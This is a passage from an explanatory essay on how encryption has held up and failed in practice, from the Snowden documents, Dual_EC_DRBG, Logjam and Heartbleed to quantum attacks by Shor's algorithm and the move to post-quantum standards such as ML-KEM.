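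HTTPS protects a chat message on its way to the company that runs the chat service, but the company can then read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. Meta (2026) says that WhatsApp provides this by default to more than 3 billion people. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) announced the same default for Messenger, a service with over a billion users. In May 2026, end-to-end encryption began to reach ordinary texting between iPhones and Android phones, according to Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) and Google's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today* (Weber, 2026). But Meta chose that same month to remove it from Instagram's direct messages, over the protests of the Global Encryption Coalition, an alliance with more than 500 members.

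Default encryption also removes a weakness that helped to defeat Enigma, whose operators sometimes chose predictable keys, such as a girlfriend's name. WhatsApp users don't choose their keys, because the phone generates them at random.

### What the Snowden documents showed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of NSA and GCHQ documents. They are the best public evidence of how a very well-funded attacker deals with modern ciphers. In *Revealed*, Ball, Borger and colleagues reported that the NSA, under a program called Bullrun, had "circumvented or cracked" much of the encryption on the internet.

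The NSA hacked into computers to copy messages before they were encrypted. It kept a database of keys for commercial products, many of them probably stolen from company servers. It also spent more than $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products and make them "exploitable". CERIAS's *Just sayin* (2013) reproduces an answer in which Edward Snowden said that people could rely on properly implemented strong encryption, but that the NSA often got around it because the computers at either end were so poorly protected.

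Der Spiegel published further documents in December 2014, which show that the NSA failed to decrypt some messages. Techdirt's *How The NSA Works Hard To Break Encryption Any Way It Can* quotes the note "No decrypt available for this OTR message" from transcripts of intercepted chats. OTR is a free program for encrypting chats. According to EFF, the NSA also seemed unable to read email encrypted with PGP, a program from 1991. The NSA had much more success with virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that companies use to link their offices.

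Matthew Green's *On the new Snowden documents* (Cryptography Engineering, 2014) found very little evidence in these documents that the NSA had broken any cipher mathematically. The only significant item on cryptanalysis was a visiting student's 2008 summer project on AES. But Green warns against reading too much into this, because the NSA wrote most of the documents for analysts and deliberately kept those analysts from learning how it decrypted what they read. Snowden does not seem to have had clearance for Bullrun either. A 2010 memo that Ball and colleagues quote says that "cryptanalytic capabilities are now coming online", but does not explain what they were.

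The documents are therefore better evidence about what the NSA's analysts could not read than about how the agency read the rest. The programs that resisted the agency had open code that outsiders had studied, and no company in the middle could hand over keys. They also had few users. That has changed. One of them, RedPhone, grew into the messaging app Signal, and WhatsApp finished adopting Signal's encryption method in 2016.

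### Wiretaps that police cannot read

Police forces have complained about encryption for decades, often with poor evidence. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), senior FBI official Amy Hess admits that the bureau had done a "really bad job" of collecting data. Three years later, The Washington Post reported that the FBI had repeatedly claimed to be locked out of nearly 7,800 devices in a year, when the correct number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

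The official count of wiretaps is more reliable. American courts must report every wiretap they authorize in criminal cases and whether police encountered encryption. The report published in 2013 was the first in which encryption defeated investigators, as Boing Boing (2013) noted. Such cases were still rare in 2015. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) gives only 13 for that year, out of 4,148 authorized wiretaps. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 525 cases among only 1,735 wiretaps.

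| Year | State wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, unreadable | Federal wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, unreadable | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | not given | 6 | 4 | The Intercept |
| 2023 | 238 | 218 | 234 | 207 | U.S. Courts |
| 2024 | 258 | 220 | 350 | 313 | U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 229 | 217 | 296 | 269 | U.S. Courts |

In 2025, police couldn't read the encrypted messages in 93 percent of the wiretaps that picked up any, even though the average wiretap cost about $93,000. This is good evidence that the encryption on ordinary phones withstands ordinary police forces. It is weaker evidence of how encryption affects their investigations, because arrests from wiretaps rose slightly that year even as the number of wiretaps fell by a quarter, and the reports don't show how many cases collapsed because police couldn't read a message.

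Some officials want a law requiring companies to maintain exceptional access, a way for police to read encrypted data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) notes that both sides of the dispute agree such access would weaken encryption for everyone. Supporters think the help to law enforcement is worth it.

### A standard with a hidden key

In the 1990s the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted people's communications while ensuring the government could always get the key. The administration abandoned the plan by 1996 after protests from the left and the right. According to Ball and colleagues, the NSA then set out to get the same access in secret, partly by writing a flawed standard.

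All encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can predict the keys. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. At each step, it uses a secret number, called its state, to calculate an output, which it releases, and a new secret state. The calculation uses two published points on an elliptic curve.

Ordinary numbers from the Diffie-Hellman example can stand in for the points, again using remainders after division by 29. Suppose the standard publishes the numbers 2 and 3, and the state is 12. The output is the remainder of 2^12, which is 7, and the new state is the remainder of 3^12, which is 16. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider who sees the output can't work out either state without solving a discrete logarithm.

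But whoever chose the 2 and the 3 may know that 2^5 leaves a remainder of 3. That person can raise the output, 7, to the fifth power and get 16,807, which leaves a remainder of 16, the new state. The next output must then be the remainder of 2^16, which is 25, and the same method predicts every later output. The real generator omits 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to test up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes very little time.

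Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not tell whether anybody held the secret exponent, since the numbers look the same either way. The memos that Ball and colleagues saw appear to confirm that the NSA engineered the weakness. According to one memo, the agency "became the sole editor" of the standard. Reuters later reported that RSA Security had accepted $10 million to make the generator the default in its software. The company denied knowingly including a back door. Within days of the first articles, NIST told people to stop using the generator. It later removed the generator from the standard.

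Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, had used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own point. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorized code in the firewalls. Researchers who compared versions of the software discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's point with another in 2012. Whoever knew the matching exponent could then decrypt the VPN traffic of Juniper's customers. The case bears directly on exceptional access because the intruders didn't need to build a back door and could take over an existing one by replacing the point.

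### A supplier that belonged to the codebreakers

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments during the second half of the twentieth century. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The two news outlets based their reporting on the services' internal histories.

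The NSA helped design the machines so that it could decrypt their messages quickly, while customers saw ciphertext that looked random. Some allies and neutral countries received weakened machines along with adversaries. Iran used them for years, and Argentina used them during the Falklands War of 1982. According to the American account, Crypto's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign diplomatic cables and other transmissions that NSA analysts worked on in the 1980s. The CIA did not sell off the business until 2018.

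Crypto AG's customers were governments, with staff whose job was to worry about compromised equipment. A few customers were suspicious, and Iran jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months in 1992. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. But most customers could not test a cipher themselves and had to trust a seller from a neutral country. Public standards such as AES leave much less opportunity to sell a rigged cipher, although a buyer still has to trust that the device uses the standard and generates its keys properly.

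### Weak keys that outlived the rules behind them

Until the late 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only if it was weak, with public keys of at most 512 bits and cipher keys of 40 bits. The government relaxed the rules by 2000, but many servers kept supporting the export keys in case some old program needed them.

In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, a team that included Green, published an attack called Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It works against a browser and a server that would both prefer strong encryption:

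1. The browser sends the server a list of the methods it supports.
2. An attacker on the network replaces the list with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman.
3. The server answers with a 512-bit prime. The browser accepts it, because the answer has the same format as one with a strong prime.
4. The attacker solves the discrete logarithm, gets the key, and forges the final messages that would have exposed the tampering.

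The last step has to be quick, which is possible because most of the work depends only on the prime and can be done in advance. The team found that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of computing on that prime, the team could break each connection in about a minute. At first the attack worked against 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites.

The same shortcut may explain the NSA's success with VPNs. The team estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could do the advance work for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. Breaking one widely used prime would have let the agency decrypt connections to about two thirds of VPN servers. The leaked documents fit this explanation but don't prove it. If the explanation is right, the NSA did attack the mathematics, and it succeeded because defenders had used short keys and shared their primes.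 Moving to 2,048 bits would have made the attack far too hard to carry out.

### Errors in the code

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites. In 2012 its developers added a feature for checking that a connection is still open. One computer sends a short piece of text and states its length, and the other sends the text back. The code did not check that the stated length matched the text, so an attacker could send four letters, state a length of 64,000, and receive the four letters followed by almost 64,000 bytes of whatever was next to them in the server's memory.

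This error, known as Heartbleed, went unnoticed for two years. The leaked memory could contain passwords, other people's messages, or the server's secret key, and reading it usually left no trace. The discoverers announced the error in April 2014. Within days, somebody used it to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency. Green lists Heartbleed among the ways the NSA could have collected the keys in its database.

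Stronger encryption would not have helped, because the attacker got the key or the plaintext from the computer that was supposed to have them. The fix was a few lines of code that checked the length. Some programming languages, including Rust, automatically prevent most errors of this kind. Meta has used Rust to add a new layer of malware protection to WhatsApp.

### Broken designs that people kept using

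Sometimes the cryptography itself fails. Even then, the worst damage has often come years after researchers published the weakness.

WEP, the original encryption for wireless networks, dates from 1997. It used the network's key to generate a string of bits for each packet of data, then combined the string with the packet, much like a page of a one-time pad. To avoid using the same string twice, it mixed in a 24-bit number that changed with each packet, which allows only 16.8 million different strings. If the sender picks the numbers at random, a number will probably repeat after about 5,000 packets, and an eavesdropper can then subtract one of the matching packets from the other, as the Venona analysts did. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a worse flaw, in which some of these numbers leaked information about the network's key.

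A replacement for WEP was on sale by 2003. In 2005 thieves entered the systems of the American retailer TJX through store wireless networks that still used WEP. They stole at least 45.7 million payment card numbers.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. Digital signatures usually sign this fingerprint rather than the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, which is called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. MD5's fingerprints have 128 bits, so finding a collision by trial should take about 2^64 steps. In 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented MD5 collisions that took a tiny fraction of that work. In 2008 another team used the weakness to forge a certificate that browsers would have trusted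 for any website.

Microsoft had by then advised others against MD5, but one of its own licensing services still signed certificates with it. In 2012, researchers discovered a spying program called Flame on computers in Iran and elsewhere. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to turn one of the service's certificates into one that could sign software, which let Flame pass itself off as an official Windows update. Their collision method was a variant that no researcher had published, so they probably had skilled cryptanalysts of their own.

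The replacement of SHA-1 went better. Wang's team published a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first collision in February 2017, using about 2^63 steps of computation. By then browser makers had mostly stopped accepting SHA-1 in certificates, but the change had taken nearly all of those twelve years.

### The phone itself

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says that when an encrypted message is too hard to break, the attacker's obvious next step is to get it before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. The device at either end has to show the message to its user, so it must hold a readable copy that an attacker could steal.

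In 2016 the FBI wanted to read the iPhone of a man who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone encrypted its data with AES, under a key that depended on a four-digit passcode and a secret built into the chip. Apple designed each passcode attempt to take about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 possibilities would have taken about 13 minutes. The phone's software prevented this by forcing delays between attempts, and it could erase the key after ten wrong ones. The FBI went to court to make Apple disable these limits, then dropped the case when an outside company sold it a way around them. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000.

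Police can also hack many phones at once. EncroChat sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 users, many of them criminals. In 2020 French police got into its servers and used them to install software on the phones. The software copied messages directly from the devices, so the police did not need to break the encryption between them. By 2023, Europol had counted 115 million conversations and more than 6,500 arrests.

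### Anderson's banks and Shamir's laws

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, studied how thieves stole money from cash machines. IBM had begun work on DES for use in such machines. British banks insisted at the time that their systems could not be at fault, and that customers who disputed a withdrawal must therefore be careless or lying.

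A typical bank calculated each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret DES key and turning part of the result into four digits. Anyone who found that key could calculate every PIN at the bank, so designers had prepared for cryptanalysis. But Anderson found that most frauds came from much simpler mistakes in how banks built and managed their systems. Bank clerks issued extra cards for other people's accounts. Thieves watched customers enter their PINs and picked up discarded receipts, which at some banks showed the full account number. One bank stored the encrypted PIN on the card but didn't link it to the account, so a thief could write somebody else's account number onto his own card and use his own PIN.

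Another bank tried to help customers remember their PINs by giving them a grid of four rows and ten columns. It told them to write a four-letter word in the squares given by their PIN and fill the rest with random letters. Anderson worked out that such a grid contains only about two dozen real words. A thief with three attempts at a cash machine normally has about one chance in 3,000 of guessing the PIN, but the grid raised his chance to one in eight.

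Anderson blamed secrecy for much of this. Banks and governments hid their failures, so designers went on defending against attacks that hardly anyone used. After a plane crash, by contrast, investigators publish the cause, and every airline can learn from it.

Shamir, who had co-invented RSA and differential cryptanalysis, drew a similar conclusion in his lecture for the 2002 Turing Award. Two of his three laws of security were that cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated, and that to halve your vulnerability, you have to double your expenditure. The second is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. By that rule, making a whole system a thousand times safer costs a thousand times as much, while making a cipher a thousand times harder to break takes only ten more bits of key.

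### Schneier's distinction

Schneier has argued since 2000, and repeated in June 2026, that people should not expect computer security to behave like cryptography. He thinks the mathematics of ciphers greatly favors the defender, whereas computer security is an arms race in which "the balance can tip from defender to attacker overnight" and back again the next night. The weaknesses are in the software, networks and users around the cipher. In 2010 he called cryptography "singularly ill-suited" to solving the main problems of network security, including viruses, identity theft and attacks that overload a website.

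Schneier seems right about this, since a longer AES key would not have prevented any of the cases above. Removing a few remaining bugs would not solve the problem either, because fixing Heartbleed did not prevent the next error in OpenSSL.

Strong ciphers still prevent some forms of mass surveillance, as Schneier himself says, and this may be their most important effect. An agency that taps a cable full of plaintext can search everybody's messages, and each additional person takes almost no extra resources to watch. The people it watches have no way to notice. Ball and colleagues report that the NSA and GCHQ wanted to regain roughly this ability by decoding all the traffic on the world's cables in real time and looking for valuable intelligence afterwards.

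Breaking into phones, by contrast, is hard to do on a large scale. At the price Feinstein gave, the $250 million that the NSA spent each year on subverting products would have paid for breaking into fewer than 300 phones. That overstates the cost, because an attacker can usually reuse a working method, but reuse risks discovery. In 2019 WhatsApp found that somebody had exploited a flaw in its calling feature to install spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group on about 1,400 phones. The method stopped working once WhatsApp fixed the flaw. WhatsApp then had about 1.5 billion users, so the campaign had reached roughly one in a million. Other campaigns have surely gone unnoticed, but even a hundred of the same size would have reached only about one user in ten thousand.

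The American government has come to rely on this protection too. In late 2024 officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had penetrated several large American phone companies. That December, officials from the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency advised people to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI had complained about the technology for years.

Attackers have to do more work per victim only if the victims don't share a weakness. Buying one company, Crypto AG, let its owners read dozens of governments' messages, and an attacker who broke a single prime could decrypt traffic from most of the world's VPNs. Websites used to have a similar problem, since anyone who stole a server's secret RSA key could often decrypt all the traffic recorded from that server. The version of web encryption published in 2018 requires a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange for each connection, so a stolen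 key can no longer decrypt old recordings, although a future quantum computer might.

When many people's records are stored in one place, a single targeted intrusion can expose as many people as mass interception would. In 2015 the US government's personnel office discovered that intruders had taken records on 21.5 million people, including the background checks of those who had applied for security clearances. An official from the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that encryption would not have helped, because the intruders had logged in with valid credentials and the system would have decrypted the records for them.

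People who exchange private messages can keep the keys on their own phones, so an attacker has to go after the phones one at a time. To treat patients, a hospital has to decrypt their records, usually on computers that many of its staff can use. An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid may not need to read any secret data.

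## 1994 to 2026: quantum computers and the replacement of public-key standards

In 1994, Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a fast method for breaking the public-key schemes that protect websites today. Most websites did not yet encrypt anything. The method needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has built, so defenders have had more than thirty years' notice of the attack. How they have used that time is some of the best evidence on whether the advantage that modern ciphers give defenders is permanent.

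### Finding a hidden period

Bob's public number in the earlier RSA example was 55. Dividing the successive powers of 2 by 55 leaves these remainders:

2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9, 18, 36, 17, 34, 13, 26, 52, 49, 43, 31, 7, 14, 28, 1

After the 1, the sequence starts again at 2, so it repeats every 20 steps. Anyone who knows this number, the period, can factor 55. Halfway through the period, 2^10 leaves a remainder of 34. Squaring 2^10 gives 2^20, which leaves 1, so 34^2 also leaves 1, and 55 divides 34^2 − 1, or 33 × 35. The largest number that divides both 33 and 55 is 11, and the largest that divides both 35 and 55 is 5. These are Bob's secret primes. Some starting numbers fail, for instance because their period is odd, but at least half work.

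With a 2,048-bit key, the period usually has around 600 digits, so no ordinary computer can follow the sequence until it repeats. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Twelve qubits can hold a superposition of all the numbers from 0 to 4,095, and the computer can calculate the remainder of 2^x for all these exponents x at once. But reading out the result gives only one random exponent and its remainder, which isn't enough to find the period.

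Shor used the even spacing of exponents that share a remainder. If the machine reads out only the remainder and gets 8, it is left with a superposition of the exponents 3, 23, 43, 63 and so on. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then combines these like waves. Most readings cancel out, and the likely ones lie near multiples of 4,096 / 20 = 204.8. If the machine reads 614, an ordinary computer looks for a simple fraction close to 614/4,096 and finds 3/20, whose denominator is the period, 20. Some readings give only a divisor of the period, and then the attacker runs the machine again.

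The same method breaks Diffie-Hellman. Alice published 3, the remainder of 2^5 after division by 29, and kept the 5 secret. Eve can have a quantum computer calculate the remainder of 2^a × 3^b for all pairs of exponents. Because 3 is the remainder of 2^5, adding 1 to b and subtracting 5 from a leaves the result unchanged. This repeating pattern reveals the 5. Elliptic curves have the same pattern, with points in place of numbers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) treats all three attacks as versions of one problem.

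Longer keys don't solve this problem. Gidney (2025) estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* that going from a 2,048-bit to a 4,096-bit RSA key makes the attacker do about six times as many basic operations on about twice as many qubits. With ordinary long multiplication, the recipient's work to decrypt a message rises eightfold. A quantum computer therefore removes the exponential gap between the work needed to use RSA and to break it, on which RSA's security depended.

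### Why AES is safer

Nobody has found a pattern in AES that Shor's method could use. The best general quantum attack on symmetric ciphers is a search method that Lov Grover, also of Bell Labs, published in 1996.

Grover's algorithm starts with a superposition of all possible keys. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the chance of reading out that key. With four keys, each has an amplitude of 1/2 and a chance of 1/4. In each step, the machine checks the keys against a known piece of text, flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude, and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. In the four-key example, the average after the flip is 1/4, so the reflection takes the three wrong keys from 1/2 to 0 and the correct one from −1/2 to 1, and the machine is certain to read out the correct key after one step.

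With N possible keys, the correct key's amplitude starts at 1/√N and at first rises by about 2/√N per step, so the search takes roughly √N steps. Finding a 128-bit key therefore takes about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, which halves the key's security in bits. Theorists have proved that no quantum method that only tries keys can do much better.

At a million steps a second, faster than any machine described below could manage, 2^64 steps would take nearly 600,000 years. Splitting the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster. Anyone who wants a larger margin can use AES-256, which keeps 128 bits of security against Grover's method. Quantum computers therefore mainly threaten the methods by which strangers agree on keys and check signatures.

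### How large a machine it takes

Physical qubits typically make an error about once in a thousand operations, and breaking RSA-2048 takes billions. Designers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit so the machine can detect and correct errors. Gidney's design uses 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use and 430 for each idle one.

The estimated size of the machine has fallen greatly since 2010. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the 2010 estimate at about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå estimated 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million with the same assumptions about the hardware, mainly by storing idle qubits more densely and doing the arithmetic approximately. He saw no way to reduce it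 by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware.

Several teams then assumed different hardware. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires connections between distant qubits. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) use atoms that lasers can move next to each other. One of their codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 atoms. Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare. In the Google paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) keep to more conventional hardware but attack elliptic-curve cryptography.

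| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
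| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | about 30,000 | about 1 hour |

The lowest estimates are the most doubtful. Most of the cat-qubit team works at Alice & Bob, a company that develops such qubits, and their main estimate assumes that a qubit goes about a hundred years without the rare kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit goes only an hour without one, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues object that the Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, and that nobody has an efficient way to identify errors in its codes.

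Existing machines are much smaller. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that they have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Experimenters using atoms as qubits have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 and have trapped about 6,100 without computing on them. Some scientists expect a machine that can break today's keys before the end of the decade or soon after, while others think it may never come, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

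Elliptic-curve cryptography will probably be broken before RSA, because its keys are much shorter than RSA keys of equal security and Shor's algorithm takes less work on shorter keys. Babbush and colleagues' method needs 70 to 90 million of the most demanding basic operations, while Gidney's needs 6.5 billion for RSA-2048. If the machine Babbush and colleagues describe did the first half of the calculation in advance, it could find a secret key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. The Bitcoin network takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might have time to redirect it.

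Google's team withheld its circuits for fear of misuse and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that the circuits exist without learning how they work. But in June 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described circuits that need similar computing resources. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* that entries to an open online contest have since cut the computing resources needed for one step of the attack's main calculation by 86 percent.

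### Harvest now, decrypt later

Attackers can collect encrypted data before they have a quantum computer that can decrypt it, a strategy security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Executive Order 14412, 2026) warns that adversaries may already be doing this with American data. A recording of an encrypted connection includes the public values from which the two sides calculated their AES key. Once a quantum computer can use Shor's algorithm to recover the key from those values, the key's length makes no difference.

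A software update can't protect encrypted messages that someone else has already copied. The Soviets had the same problem when they learned that the Americans were reading their old telegrams. A cipher therefore has to resist every attack that anyone will find for as long as the message matters.

The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cipher takes y years, and a quantum computer that can break the cipher arrives in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will be exposed too early. A hospital that must keep records private for 50 years and needs eight years to change its systems would have to be confident that no such computer will appear for 58 years.

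Replacing signatures is less urgent, because nobody can use a quantum computer built in 2035 to forge a software update for a phone in 2026. But it has to happen before such a computer exists, and in some cases it is impossible. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins held under an old type of address that reveals the public key. Many of the owners have lost their secret keys, so they cannot move the coins to a safer scheme.

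### A second open contest

In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to submit post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It accepted 69 entries the next year and again invited the public to attack them.

Several of the strongest entries were based on lattices. Here is a miniature version of how they work, in which all calculations keep only the last two digits. Bob's secret is a pair of numbers, a = 3 and b = 5. He publishes some equations about them, each with a small error in the total:

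| Bob's equation | Correct total | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| 12a + 7b | 71 | 72 |
| 31a + 44b | 13 | 12 |
| 58a + 90b | 24 | 25 |

To send Bob a single bit, Alice adds up a random selection of the equations. If she picks the first and third, she gets 70a + 97b = 97. If the bit is 0, she sends this unchanged. If it is 1, she adds 50 to the total, which makes it 47. Bob puts his secret numbers into the left side and gets 95. Subtracting 95 from 47 gives 52, which is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If the bit were 0, he would have got 2.

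Without the errors, Eve could find the secret with school algebra, by multiplying equations and subtracting them from each other. With the errors, those same steps make the errors grow until they are too large for her to recover the answer. In this small example she could try every pair of numbers, but real schemes have hundreds of unknowns, too many for that. The totals that correct equations could produce form a regular grid of points in many dimensions, called a lattice. Bob's published totals are a point slightly off the grid, and finding his secret amounts to finding the nearest grid point.

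NIST made its first choices in July 2022 and published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use lattices. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, needs only a secure hash function, much like Lamport's yes-or-no scheme. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, although it had decided against a backup after the AES contest.

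NIST had good reason to be more careful this time. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then a researcher at IBM, broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of NIST's three remaining finalists for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. In July NIST kept another scheme, SIKE, for further study, partly because its keys were very short. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, using a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. Interesting Engineering quotes Kani as saying that his original problem had nothing to do with cryptography.

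SIKE's secret was a route from one elliptic curve to another. Its public key gave the destination and showed where the route took certain points. Castryck and Decru guessed the first part of the route and used the information about those points to "glue" two curves together. According to Kani's theorem, the result splits apart again in a particular way if the guess is right, so they could confirm each part of the route before guessing the next. Shannon had warned in 1949 about this weakness, where an attacker can find a key piece by piece.

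In both cases, public review found the attack before the scheme became a standard, but very late. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the method behind SIKE from 2011, and years of review had found no fatal flaw. Ordinary computers could break both, so they were less secure than the schemes they were supposed to replace. Far more people have studied the lattice problem behind ML-KEM than ever studied SIKE, but that problem dates from 2005, as Rainbow did, so its age alone is not very reassuring.

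### Should the old layer stay?

A hybrid combines two schemes that rest on different assumptions. Typically, a browser and a server carry out both an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then mix the two results into one AES key. An attacker has to break both exchanges to get the key. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic, tested SIKE alongside an elliptic curve on real connections. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic curve still protected recordings of those connections against ordinary computers.

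Cryptographers disagree about whether to keep the second layer. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argues for keeping it. He notes that a 2010 paper estimated that breaking lattices of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 steps, and that a series of small improvements in attacks has since brought the figure far below that. Three more papers between October 2025 and February 2026 each claimed to reduce the security of lattice schemes by a few more bits. The reference software for ML-KEM has also needed three rounds of emergency patches, because an attacker could learn about the key by timing the software. Bernstein compares the elliptic-curve layer to a seat belt because it adds almost no overhead.

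The opponent he quotes does not consider the risk severe, because no known attack makes much use of the special structure of ML-KEM's lattices. The NSA does not require hybrids for American national security systems. It argues that they make software more complicated and would require users to make another change later to remove the old layer. At the end of June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, was voting on a document describing the use of ML-KEM alone for web encryption. By Bernstein's account, the document had lost an earlier vote.

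For now Bernstein seems to have the better argument. The extra layer adds 32 bytes to messages of about 1,100 bytes, and SIKE shows how suddenly a new scheme can fail. However, a quantum computer would break the elliptic curve, leaving only ML-KEM as protection. Pairing ML-KEM with HQC would help against a quantum attacker, but it would add much more data. Pappalardo and colleagues, who recommend hybrids during the transition, also want people to put as much effort into quantum attacks on the new schemes as they have put into Shor's algorithm. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on unused variants of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

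Another precaution is crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their owners can easily swap one scheme for another. But a system that supports several schemes may let an attacker choose the weakest, as in the Logjam attack.

### The migration so far

In 2022 the US government set a goal of moving its systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a 2024 draft from NIST would discourage public-key schemes with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Gidney supports these dates. He doesn't predict a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but writes, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

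Executive Order 14412, of June 22, 2026, brought part of the deadline forward. Federal agencies must use post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order excludes national security systems, which have their own schedule. Government contractors are also to comply by the end of 2030, under a rule that officials have yet to write. The order sets no date for less important systems, so 2035 presumably still applies to them. It also calls for guidance on listing the cryptography inside each product, since many organizations don't know where they use RSA. In December, after new results from AI developers, the NSA urged operators of classified networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

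The web has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest. Chrome turned on hybrid key exchange by default in 2024, and in October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the traffic people sent through its network used post-quantum encryption. Most users never noticed, because the change came with an ordinary browser update. The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature, and every connection to a website involves several signatures. Many cars, meters and industrial machines also have a fixed public key for checking updates, and replacing the key may mean replacing the chip.

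### An advantage that needs renewal

Symmetric ciphers come close to giving defenders a permanent advantage over attackers with quantum computers, because users have to double the key length at most, which takes little extra computation.

Public-key cryptography gives defenders an advantage that they must renew, and so far the cost of renewing it looks modest. In 2024 the White House estimated that federal agencies, excluding national security systems, would spend about $7.1 billion on the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. A quantum computer that breaks RSA may well cost an attacker billions too, and if ML-KEM remains secure, that computer will be useless against connections that have switched to it.

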